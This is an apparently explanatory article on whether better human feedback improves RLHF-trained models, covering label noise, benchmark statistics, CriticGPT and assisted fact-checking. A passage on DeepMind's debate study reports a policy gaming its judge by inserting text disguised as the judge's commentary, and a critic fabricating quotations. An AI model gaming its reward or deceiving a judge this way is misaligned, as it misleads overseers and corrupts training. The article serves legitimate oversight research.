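# Testing whether better human feedback trains better models: benchmarks for RLHF data quality

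## How labels become a training signal, and what makes one better

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. A rater, usually a paid worker, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these judgements, train a second model to predict them, and adjust the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer but can't write down a rule for one. It became widely known through ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022.

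Human judgements are unreliable because raters get tired, miss errors in long answers, and favour responses that are longer or that flatter the user. Developers have tried giving raters better tools, stricter instructions, or help from a critic, a model that comments on a response's faults. Some also collect written critiques along with the raters' choices. All of this costs money, and it is hard to tell whether it improves the training signal.

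### From preference pair to policy

The unit of data is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label marking the better. Most developers turn such labels into scores with a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026, gives the standard form. Each response has a hidden score r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

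P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater is equally likely to prefer either response when their scores are equal, but has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-scoring one when the gap is 1 and a 95% chance when it is 3. The model therefore allows for human error, since raters sometimes pick the worse response, and do so more often when the two are close. It also implies that the error rate approaches zero as the gap widens, which is optimistic for tired raters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a correction from 2017, in which Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time. Half of those random choices are right by chance, so raters would still make errors on 5% of even the most obvious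 pairs.

The model that learns the scores is the reward model. Engineers usually build one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and response. Training minimises the average, over all pairs, of

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's. Wrong labels have a disproportionately large effect on the scores. For example, if the reward model already scores the truly better response 2 points higher, a correct label barely moves the scores, while a wrong one pushes them about seven times as hard (the slope of the loss is 0.12 for the correct label and 0.88 for the wrong one).

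The policy is the language model under training. The usual objective, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π‖π0),

where x is a prompt, y a response that the policy π generates, and π0 the model as it stood before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from π0, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only trustworthy on responses like those it learned from. Without it, training tends to end in overoptimisation, where the reward keeps rising while true quality falls. The objective has an exact optimum:

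π(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/β).

The best policy reweights the old model's probabilities by exponentiated reward, so a small score gap can have a large effect. With β = 0.1, a response that scores 0.5 above another has its odds multiplied by about 148, even if that 0.5 is a reward model error. The size of a score gap therefore affects training, but ranking accuracy, the share of test pairs that a reward model puts in the right order, does not measure it. This is one reason why equally accurate reward models can train different policies.

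In practice, a reinforcement learning algorithm only approaches this optimum. Rafailov and colleagues showed that rearranging the same formula makes it possible to train the policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. Best-of-N uses a reward model without training the policy, by sampling N responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest score. It shows what a reward model selects for and takes little compute.

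### Human preferences in 2026

Human comparisons were central to training InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for ChatGPT. According to Lambert, its reward model learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and the policy then trained on another 31,000 prompts. Current recipes have more stages and combine human preference labels with three other signals. Verifiable rewards come from a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. Rubrics are lists of criteria for a particular prompt, which an LLM judge (a language model that grades in place of a person) applies to each response. In AI feedback, a language model replaces the human rater and chooses the better of two responses.

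In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a product head at Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, says that more than half of the company's training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably under a quarter six months before. Much of that work is building simulated websites and tasks for models to practise in. In November, the Chinese business site 虎嗅网 described the same shift from labelling towards tasks, environments and verifiers in *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026).

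A good part of this still depends on preference labels. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study comparing rubrics with preferences, describes the two as the dominant forms of supervision where no program can check the answer. Rubrics may themselves depend on preferences. The method in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge by them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the label on a preference pair, so a wrong label teaches the system to write the wrong criteria.

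Price is the strongest argument for AI feedback. Lambert estimates that a single human preference costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI judgement costs less than a cent. Academic work often finds that the two perform about equally well in training, yet the leading companies still treat human data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisier but less biased than AI labels. An assisted label, from a rater who has read a critic's comments, presumably falls somewhere in between, with less of the rater's noise but some of the critic's bias. Whether that helps depends on how well the later stages of training tolerate each kind of error.

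### Four places to look for an improvement

**Label correctness** is the earliest and cheapest point at which to measure feedback quality. Researchers give raters items with known answers and count how many they get right, with and without help. OpenAI did this with CriticGPT, a critic that helps raters find errors in code. Any change is easy to trace to the raters because no model has been trained on the labels yet. It remains unclear whether the reward model learns anything from the corrections. Suppose a fraction e of labels are flipped at random and the true chance of preferring A is p. The observed chance is then e + (1 − 2e)p, which stays above one half whenever p does, provided e is below one half. With enough data, the reward model can still recover the right order. Removing purely random errors may therefore reduce the data needed and widen the score gaps without changing many rankings.

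Rating errors can also follow a pattern, with some items mislabeled more often than others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the chance of a wrong label, ρ, vary from item to item. The expected training loss on an item is (1 − ρ) times the loss against the true label plus ρ times the loss against the wrong one. If raters are wrong more than half the time, as they might be on a subtle bug in fluent code, the wrong label carries more weight, and more data of the same kind reinforces the error. A critic can help most in these cases, which an average error rate can hide.

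The next measure is **reward-model accuracy**, the share of held-out items on which the reward model gives the best response the top score. Benchmarks make this measurement quick and repeatable. But treating higher accuracy as progress assumes that the test items resemble the responses the policy will produce during training, and training pushes the policy toward the responses that the reward model overrates.

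A downstream test evaluates the trained policy or best-of-N selections, so it includes the effects of optimization pressure. Experts or LLM judges compare the outputs, or the policy is run on separate tests. This costs far more, and randomness in training adds noise. It also assumes that the judges' preferences match those of users.

**Value to users** is the last place, and the others are meant to serve it. It means that people who rely on the model get correct answers and finish their work. Ratings and return visits are only indirect evidence of this, since people may also like being flattered. By this point a new release usually differs from the old one in many ways, so it is very hard to trace a gain to better labels.

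Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between the fidelity of feedback and the capability of the policy in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training with less human input. They separate the two measurements because a policy and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent criteria stays the same.

### What a controlled comparison would need

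A convincing experiment would randomly assign raters to label the same prompts and response pairs with or without a critic's comments. If the two groups saw different prompts, the experiment couldn't separate the effect of the comments from the effect of the prompts.

The budgets also have to match, because reading comments takes time and makes each label more expensive. If assistance triples the cost of a label, one assisted rater should be compared with a majority vote of three unassisted raters. If unassisted raters each err independently on 25% of pairs, the majority errs on only 15.6%. An assisted rater with an 18% error rate would then be more accurate than one unassisted rater, but less accurate than the three who could be hired for the same money.

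A further arm should use the critic alone. Without this arm, a gain in the assisted arm might just mean that the critic's verdicts are better than the raters' and that the raters are passing them on. In that case, the developer could get similar labels from the critic for far less money. The human contribution is whatever the assisted arm achieves beyond both the unassisted and critic-only arms.

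From there on, every arm should use the same starting model, training procedure and tuning effort. Each arm needs several random seeds, because two runs on the same data do not give the same model, and the comparison should use the average and spread of the results. Lambert advises developers to run several seeds and keep the strongest result, which makes sense for building a product, but in a comparison it would favour the arm with more runs. Scores also vary between evaluation runs of the same model. For the Olmo 3 models from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert reports a typical standard deviation of 1.24 points on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, and 1.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 0.22 on the broad knowledge test MMLU. A one-point lead on AlpacaEval from a single run of each model is therefore well within the noise. It would also help to compare the policies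 at several distances from π0, because a reward model that does well under light optimisation may fail under heavy optimisation.

Experts who took no part in the labelling should judge the outputs without knowing which arm of the experiment produced them. Raters who have worked with a critic for weeks may have adopted its standards for a good answer. An LLM judge related to the critic may also be biased, as Lambert notes evidence that language models favour their own responses over other models'.

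Commercial buyers already run a small part of this design. According to 虎嗅网, AI companies now run ablations on purchased data, training with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be very poor. An ablation shows whether a batch of data helps, but not whether spending the same money differently would have helped more.

### Errors in the test labels

Improved labelling can raise a benchmark score without improving any model. Take a reward model that picks the truly better response 90% of the time, and a test set in which 25% of the labels are wrong, at random and in both directions. The model earns credit when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong:

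0.90 × 0.75 + 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.70.

Now relabel the same test set more carefully, so that only 10% of the labels are wrong:

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82.

A reward model's measured accuracy can rise by 12 points without any change to the model if the test labels contain fewer errors. When a share e of the labels are wrong, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of e + a(1 − 2e). The measured difference between two models is the real difference multiplied by 1 − 2e, so at 25% error a real lead of 4 points is measured as 2. A team that trains on assisted labels should therefore score its old and new reward models on one fixed test set, with labels from an independent source.

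The formula also limits how high a model can score without matching errors in the labels. A perfect reward model measured against labels with 25% random error gets 75%. For example, *TamilEOT* (2026), a speech recognition dataset for detecting when a telephone speaker has finished talking, estimates that 97.1% of its test labels are right and warns that a score much above this would mean agreeing with the labellers' mistakes. This danger is more immediate for preference data, where a reward model can learn a critic's mistakes and get credit for them if the same critic helped to label both the training set and the test set. If the training and test labels share errors on 10% of the items, a model that is right 90% of the time could score 100%.

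The amount of noise in real preference data remains uncertain. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong, on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39.0% of HH-RLHF and 47.8% of SHP. It is safer to treat these figures as a measure of how hard the labels are to predict than as error rates, because a correct label can also be hard to predict when people's tastes differ or the two responses are equally good. If the figures were error rates, SHP's labels would be hardly more accurate than coin tosses. The low figures also need caution. UltraFeedback's labels, for example, come from a language model, and a bias that the model applied consistently could be hard for Cleanlab to distinguish from a valid pattern.

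### Sampling error

Even if every test label is correct, a model's score depends partly on which items happen to be in the test. If a model answers a share p of n independent items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a reward-model benchmark with 1,865 items. For a model with 75% accuracy on a test of that size, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25/1,865), or about 1 percentage point, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 2 points either way.

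Testing two reward models on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because the items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. Suppose one model is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 1,865 items, or about 187. The standard error of the difference between their scores is then about √(0.10/1,865), or 0.7 percentage points. A lead must be about 1.4 points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, which means one model gets about 107 of those 187 items right and the other gets 80. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests would double the required lead to about 2.8 points.

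Both figures are optimistic. RewardBench 2's headline score is a plain average over six subject areas, the smallest with 102 items, so each item in a small area carries more weight. If each area worked as a simple accuracy test at 75%, the standard error of the headline score would be about 1.2 points. Results on items built in the same way also tend to be correlated, which makes the effective sample smaller than the item count. The calculation covers only the variation from the choice of items, and retraining the reward model with another seed would add more.

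Expert comparisons of policies are usually much smaller. With 500 prompts and two evenly matched policies, the standard error of the win rate is 2.2 points, so a 52% win rate doesn't show that one policy is better.

### Agreement is not correctness

When no answer key exists, the natural way to check labels is to have several people label the same pairs and measure how often they agree. But raters can agree either because they are right or because they make the same mistake. If two raters are each right 75% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of pairs (0.75² + 0.25²) when their errors are independent, and on every pair when they always err together.

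Assistance can raise agreement between raters while making their labels less accurate. Suppose two independent raters are each right on 75% of pairs, so they agree on 62.5%. If both always follow the same critic, which is right on 70% of pairs, their agreement rises to 100% and their accuracy falls to 70%. Real raters won't always follow the critic, but any shared source of advice will push agreement up, whether the advice is good or bad. A rise in agreement after a critic is introduced is therefore weak evidence that the labels have improved.

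Raw agreement can also mislead when most of the grades are the same, because judges will then often agree by chance. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four LLM judges graded legal answers and agreed on correctness 94.2% of the time, but judges assigning grades at random in the same proportions would have agreed 74.7% of the time. Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa statistics correct for this by measuring how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the judges achieved, which here is (94.2 − 74.7)/(100 − 74.7), or 0.77. That is still substantial agreement, though kappa doesn't detect errors that all four judges share.

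Some benchmarks have the same weakness in their answer keys. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues kept a label only when two language models independently gave the same verdict. This rule removes many careless errors but keeps any mistake that both models make. It probably also drops some of the hard cases that would distinguish a good reward model from a weaker one. For the mathematics questions, they took a majority vote and then checked every item by hand.

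Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may want different things from an answer. Kaufmann and colleagues note that most systems deal with this by learning the group's average preference. That may be the best available approach for matters of taste, but it is a poor way to settle facts. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a model should be aware of a misconception that half of all people hold, without asserting it half the time.

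A common extension of the Bradley-Terry model multiplies the score gap by a coefficient for the rater's reliability, which is zero for someone who chooses at random and very large for someone who never errs. Comparisons alone cannot determine this coefficient, because reliable raters judging close pairs can produce the same data as careless raters judging pairs in which one response is clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that estimating it requires a reference reward whose values are already known.

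Agreement between labellers is still some evidence that a label is correct. In the *TamilEOT* speech data, seven labellers unanimously contradicted three of the 197 human reference labels, and listening to the recordings again showed that the seven were right. Testing whether labels are correct requires checking the original material in this way, or using items whose answers are known before any rater sees them, such as working code with a deliberately inserted bug.

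## CriticGPT: a critic that helps raters find errors

OpenAI tested model-written critiques with human evaluators two years before CriticGPT. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a language model on critiques that people had written, then showed its critiques to some of the labellers who were reviewing summaries. Each summary answered a question about a text, such as what creates the tension in a short story. The labellers listed every fault they could find and rated the summary from 1 to 7. One group worked without the model's critiques, while the other saw up to eight and could adopt any of them with a click.

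Assisted labellers found faults in 78% of the summaries the model had written, compared with 54% for unassisted labellers. The average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9.

Harsher ratings aren't necessarily more accurate. The researchers made the model critique even perfect summaries, so assisted labellers always saw a list of complaints. A uniform drop in ratings would also leave preference data unchanged, because the same response would still be rated higher.

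To test whether the extra faults were real, Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw in each. Assistance helped other labellers find these flaws: they found the recorded flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without, with a standard error of about 5 points on each figure. The people who had written the summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones. But assisted labellers submitted more critiques overall, so the number of invalid critiques rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4 per summary. Assisted labellers edited only 15.3% of the comments they adopted.

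### Inserting bugs to create known errors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to computer code. Its critic, CriticGPT, belongs to the GPT-4 family. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes lines from the answer and comments on each one. The questions and answers came from the data OpenAI was using to train ChatGPT, and the researchers kept answers that were at least half Python.

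To build the critic, OpenAI first had raters edit subtle bugs into ChatGPT answers, a step it calls tampering. The raters then described each bug as if they had caught it in code review. In one example, the original function creates several separate empty lists, and the edited version creates several references to a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. To keep the bugs hard to find, OpenAI asked raters to run an existing critic three times and check that it missed the bug at least once, but didn't strictly enforce this.

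The same rater then compared four critiques of the tampered code, three from models and one made from the rater's own description. The form did not name the sources, but raters could presumably recognise their own words, and they tended to overrate their own critiques. For the final evaluation, OpenAI made sure nobody rated their own critique.

The rest of the training was standard RLHF, with the raters' overall rankings of critiques as the preference data. OpenAI then added a search that generates 28 critiques of an answer and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score, after adding a bonus for each passage the critique comments on. A larger bonus produces longer critiques.

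Tampering was important to the result. Critics trained only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation graded by GPT-4.

### What makes a good critique

Raters answered separate questions about each critique on scales from 1 to 7, because a single overall score would hide how critiques differ. For example, one critique might describe a serious bug correctly but also make a false claim, while another raises two trivial points and gets nothing wrong.

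Critique-bug inclusion, the narrowest measure, is whether the critique points out a particular bug that someone has already described. Comprehensiveness is whether the critique covers every clear and severe problem. The other two measures cover false alarms. A nitpick is a small, useless complaint, and a hallucinated problem is one that doesn't exist.

In one published sample, CriticGPT made one good criticism and one weak one. The task was to write a function that opens files only inside a folder called /safedir. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder called /safedir2. CriticGPT pointed out this security hole. It also objected that the code opened files only for reading, which might not suit someone who wanted to write to them, although the task didn't mention writing.

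Raters agreed much more on critique-bug inclusion, which is whether a critique identifies the known bug, than on the other questions. Without a known bug, each rater must first review the code, and two raters who notice different faults will prefer different critiques. With a description of the bug, they only have to check whether a comment matches it. Raters also agreed more on which of two critiques was better overall when they had a known bug. Agreement based on a known bug is sounder than agreement that comes from following the same adviser, because the person who inserted the bug knows it is there.

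But the measure covers only the bugs people think to insert. Before the search step was added, CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. As a result, its critiques could be less comprehensive than ordinary ChatGPT's on natural bugs, even though it did better on the inserted ones.

### Results for raters, critic and team

The human reviewers came from the pool that produced ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about fifty minutes on each critique. But they caught far fewer inserted bugs than either CriticGPT or ordinary ChatGPT, and other raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to theirs more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and secondarily to gaps in their knowledge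 of particular code libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

For natural errors, the researchers used ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down with a clear explanation. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 62.8% of comparisons, and to ordinary ChatGPT's in 62.7%. The "63%" in the paper's abstract refers to the comparison with people, while the "63%" in OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), refers to the comparison with ChatGPT.

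Both test sets were somewhat unfavourable to the critic, which makes its lead more impressive. Raters had screened the inserted bugs against earlier critics, and a person had already caught every natural bug. But the natural set leaves out errors that no rater noticed, and a critic could add most to the training data by catching those.

In the team condition, the reviewer started from CriticGPT's draft critique and could keep, edit or delete its comments. Raters preferred the team's critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are about half as wide as the usual 95% ones. The 95% intervals would be about 56% to 65% for the team and 58% to 67% for CriticGPT alone. Both clearly beat unassisted people, and there is no sign that raters preferred the team's critiques to CriticGPT's.

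People working with CriticGPT mainly filtered its critiques, often deleting comments and seldom writing new ones. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated problems. The human-CriticGPT team also achieved a better combination of coverage and accuracy than CriticGPT alone did at any setting. A critic-only arm is meant to detect this kind of human contribution.

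OpenAI wrote that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is how often a second rater preferred the assisted critique, not how often the assisted person judged the code correctly. These second raters also came from the pool whose rankings had trained CriticGPT, so part of its advantage may be that it had learned their tastes. This objection applies less to the inserted-bug results, because whether a critique mentions a particular bug depends little on its style.

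### Catching more and inventing more

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch the real bug, but also more likely to report one that doesn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found this trade-off throughout the project, and the bonus in their search step lets a developer choose the balance. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate RLHF dataset at each setting and train on it, which they considered prohibitively expensive.

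CriticGPT's two main test sets contain only faulty code. They show how often a critique of faulty code contains a false claim, but not how often the critic would object to working code. Raters need to know this too, because many answers in a preference dataset are correct.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured both rates for a recent model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on short Python programs. The 110 faulty programs had passed the tests visible to the reviewing model and failed hidden ones, so their faults were harder than average to find. A single reading caught 10.7% of them. When the model read each program eight times, and a serious objection in any one reading counted as a flag, it caught 30.0% of the faulty programs and also flagged 16.0% of the correct ones. Pooling twenty readings from three families of models raised these figures to 48.2% and 36.0%.

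At these rates, a flag is more likely to be correct when bugs are more common. If half of the programs are faulty, 65% of those flagged after eight readings have a bug. If only a tenth are faulty, the share falls to 17%, because 3.0% of all programs are correctly flagged and 14.4% wrongly. A rater who believed every flag would then mark down nearly five good programs for each faulty one.

A false claim does little harm if the rater can recognise it. But a rater who needs help finding a bug may also need help judging whether the critic's account of it is right. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, raises this problem about critiques in general. OpenAI acknowledged that raters sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading about hallucinated problems, but did not report how often.

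OpenAI's later work on a code reviewer for software engineers offers a way to think about the choice. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, aim for comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

A false alarm wastes an engineer's time and erodes trust in the tool, so engineers accept missing some bugs in return for fewer bad comments. In preference labelling, a false alarm does further harm if the rater believes it and gives a wrong label. Nobody has published an estimate of that harm, so we can't yet use the formula to work out how many comments a rater should see.

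### The audit of "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data, mostly from tasks without code, that a first rater had called "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, a second rater gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the answers a first rater had called flawless.

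The 24% applies to answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% applies to answers rated flawless in general. A critic that picks out the worst answers would create a gap between these figures even if no reviewer read its comments, so the gap doesn't show that critiques made reviewers four times as good at finding mistakes.

Suppose an unaided second rater would mark down 6% of all answers. If the critic flags a share f of all answers, including a share c of that 6%, then unaided raters would mark down 0.06c/f of the flagged answers. Selection alone would produce a rate of 24% if the critic flagged a quarter of the data and caught every bad answer, or if it flagged a fifth and caught 80% of them. If it flagged half the data, selection could produce a rate of at most 12%, and the critic's comments would have to account for the rest of the 24%.

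McAleese and colleagues don't report the share of answers that the critic flagged, so how much of the gap comes from selection and how much from assistance can't be determined. The part due to assistance could include false claims that reviewers accepted, because no independent expert checked the verdicts. A better design would send the same flagged answers to two groups of reviewers, one with the comments hidden, and add a random sample of unflagged answers. Experts who didn't know the critic's verdicts would then check the disputed cases.

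The audit is still good evidence that a critic can help a developer choose which answers to recheck. Reviewers who rechecked 1,000 flagged answers with their critiques would substantially downgrade about 240, compared with about 60 if they rechecked 1,000 answers in general without critiques. For cleaning a dataset, it doesn't much matter whether the gain comes from selecting the answers or from showing reviewers the critiques, as long as the downgrades are right.

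### Whether raters choose the better response

Most of CriticGPT's results concern critiques, but RLHF data usually consists of choices between two responses. Finding more errors does not necessarily lead to better choices. A rater may already prefer the better response without noticing the bug in the other one. The critic may also find a real bug in one response and invent one in the other, leaving the rater no better able to choose between them.

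In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI describe a smaller experiment that directly tested whether critiques help raters choose the better of two solutions. For difficult programming-contest problems, they paired a solution that passed the tests with one that failed. Raters had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running the code, and some of them saw a critique of each. Raters who saw critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

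The researchers suspect that the comparison put the critic at a disadvantage. They sampled many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but used only one critique per solution. Those critiques came from an early version of the critic, without the search step. The critic might have done better with more computing power.

Saunders and colleagues ran into a similar problem in 2022. They first tested their critic on comparisons between summaries, measuring accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Human-written critiques made a single labeller significantly more accurate. The model's critiques brought gains too small to distinguish from noise, and the researchers moved on to counting faults, where effects were easier to detect.

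In both projects, model critiques helped people find more errors but did not clearly help them choose between responses. The critics were far weaker than today's, so these results are poor evidence about what a 2026 model could do. They more strongly support the conclusion that counting the errors people catch is no substitute for measuring the accuracy of their preference labels.

### The missing comparison of trained policies

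McAleese and colleagues write that an ideal evaluation would compare code from policies trained on ratings made with and without a critic's help. Because that was too expensive, they assumed that helping raters catch more bugs would lead to a better policy. They note that this assumption might fail because critics can remove some human biases from the labels but may introduce new ones, and consistent biases could make the trained policy worse.

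For example, if raters accepted the complaint about read-only files whenever it came up, the reward model would learn to prefer code with unnecessary options for writing to files, and the policy would learn to produce it. More data would average out random human errors but not this one, because the critic makes the same mistake with every rater.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) provides experimental evidence that a model's suggestions can shift labels in a consistent direction. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people to mark the themes in excerpts from community conversations, many of them about vaccines. Some worked alone and others saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions did not make people faster, but they made most groups more confident and moved the distribution of labels significantly towards the model's.

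Schroeder and colleagues then used the assisted labels to grade the model that had suggested them, and its measured performance rose. The effect may be weaker for CriticGPT, because finding bugs is less subjective than their task and a rater can sometimes check a claim by running the code. It may be stronger when the bug is too subtle for the rater to check.

No laboratory appears to have published the comparison that McAleese and colleagues described. In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into its labelling pipeline, but it has not released results showing how this affected the policies it trained. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, wrote with colleagues in December 2025 that the earlier research was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

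The OpenAI post introduced CriticGPT's successor, a reviewer that can explore a whole codebase and run programs. Engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. This is encouraging evidence that the reviewer is useful, though engineers may act on comments that are harmless or merely plausible, and it is not evidence about preference labels. According to the post, when OpenAI trains models to write code, it relies on automated checks that look for as many mistakes as possible, even if they raise false alarms. For coding tasks, the company seems to have moved some of the work from assisted raters to automated graders.

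The closest published experiment comes from Google DeepMind and has no human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained policies to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker language model as the judge. The judge was shown only the solution in one arm, and in the other was also shown a critique from a critic rewarded for persuading it that the solution was wrong. Neither arm used the known correct answers in training, so the researchers could use them to check whether the policy was really improving.

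Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it. A policy trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the correct answers. The critic made a larger difference later in training. Without it, the policy learned to fool the judge, sometimes by inserting text made to look like the judge's own commentary, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. Counting errors on a fixed set of answers would have missed this benefit, because it appeared only as the policy changed in response to the reward.

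However, the two arms used different training procedures. The critic arm's learning rate was four times lower, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Slower training could explain some of that arm's stability. The critic also learned to seize on ambiguous wording in the problems and, when the researchers weakened the judge, to make up quotations from the solution. Without a word limit, it won almost every argument by writing at length.

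Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that a critic helped only when it classified answers better than the judge did and the judge treated the critic's claims as something to verify. Any benefit to human raters may depend on similar conditions.

DeepMind also kept training its critic alongside the policy, whereas CriticGPT was a finished model, and a labelling team would normally give raters one fixed version for a whole round of data collection. This difference matters because when Kenton and colleagues tried fixed critics in preliminary runs, the resulting policies did no better than those trained without a critic, and some did worse.

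## Assisted raters and weak judges checked against known answers

Most of the CriticGPT results count the errors raters found. Two later studies instead score the final label as right or wrong. In the first, paid raters check facts with varying amounts of AI help. In the second, a weaker language model replaces the raters and judges whether a stronger model's answer is correct.

### Fact-checking with an AI assistant

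In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters from Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, researched each sentence online and decided whether it was accurate. The answer key was the majority verdict of three specially trained fact-checkers, so it too is a form of human agreement.

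The AI assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro fine-tuned on human demonstrations. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. The model's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with the majority, ranging from 0.5 to 1.

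On its own, the model matched the answer key on 87.7% of sentences. Individual unassisted raters matched the key 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six raters matched it 80.6% of the time (an appendix gives 84.7%).

Raters were more useful where the model was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 0.62 or less, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. A hybrid that uses the raters' verdict on those sentences and the model's on the rest was right on 89.3% of the full set, only 1.6 points better than the model alone. Even perfect raters on those 280 sentences would have raised the total to only about 93.5%, because the model's other mistakes were on sentences it was confident about. Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably inflates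 it a little.

### Evidence helps more than verdicts

The next experiments tested which parts of the assistant's output raters should see. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, rated the sentences on which the model was least confident. One group worked unassisted, another saw the search results, and a third also saw the quotations the model had selected as evidence. Other groups saw various combinations of the model's reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw a short "debate" made of two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

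On the 280 uncertain sentences, search results with evidence raised individual accuracy from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). No other form of help made a statistically significant difference. Because nine assisted groups were each compared with the same baseline, a p-value of 0.023 is fairly weak support for a real improvement.

The more interesting result comes from splitting the sentences by whether the assistant model judged them correctly. Jain and colleagues define under-reliance as a rater getting a sentence wrong when the assistant got it right. Over-reliance is when the assistant's help makes raters less accurate than they would have been alone on the sentences it got wrong.

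| What raters saw | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other two figures in its row and the model's 60.5% accuracy.)

Showing raters the model's verdict reduced under-reliance the most but caused severe over-reliance. Raters gained about 15 points when the model was right and lost about 16 when it was wrong. Adding the model's confidence didn't solve this over-reliance, even though that confidence was low on all of these sentences. Evidence alone gave a smaller benefit and did no measurable harm. A rater who reads a quotation from a website still has to decide what it implies, and the quotation may be useful even if the model drew the wrong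 conclusion from it.

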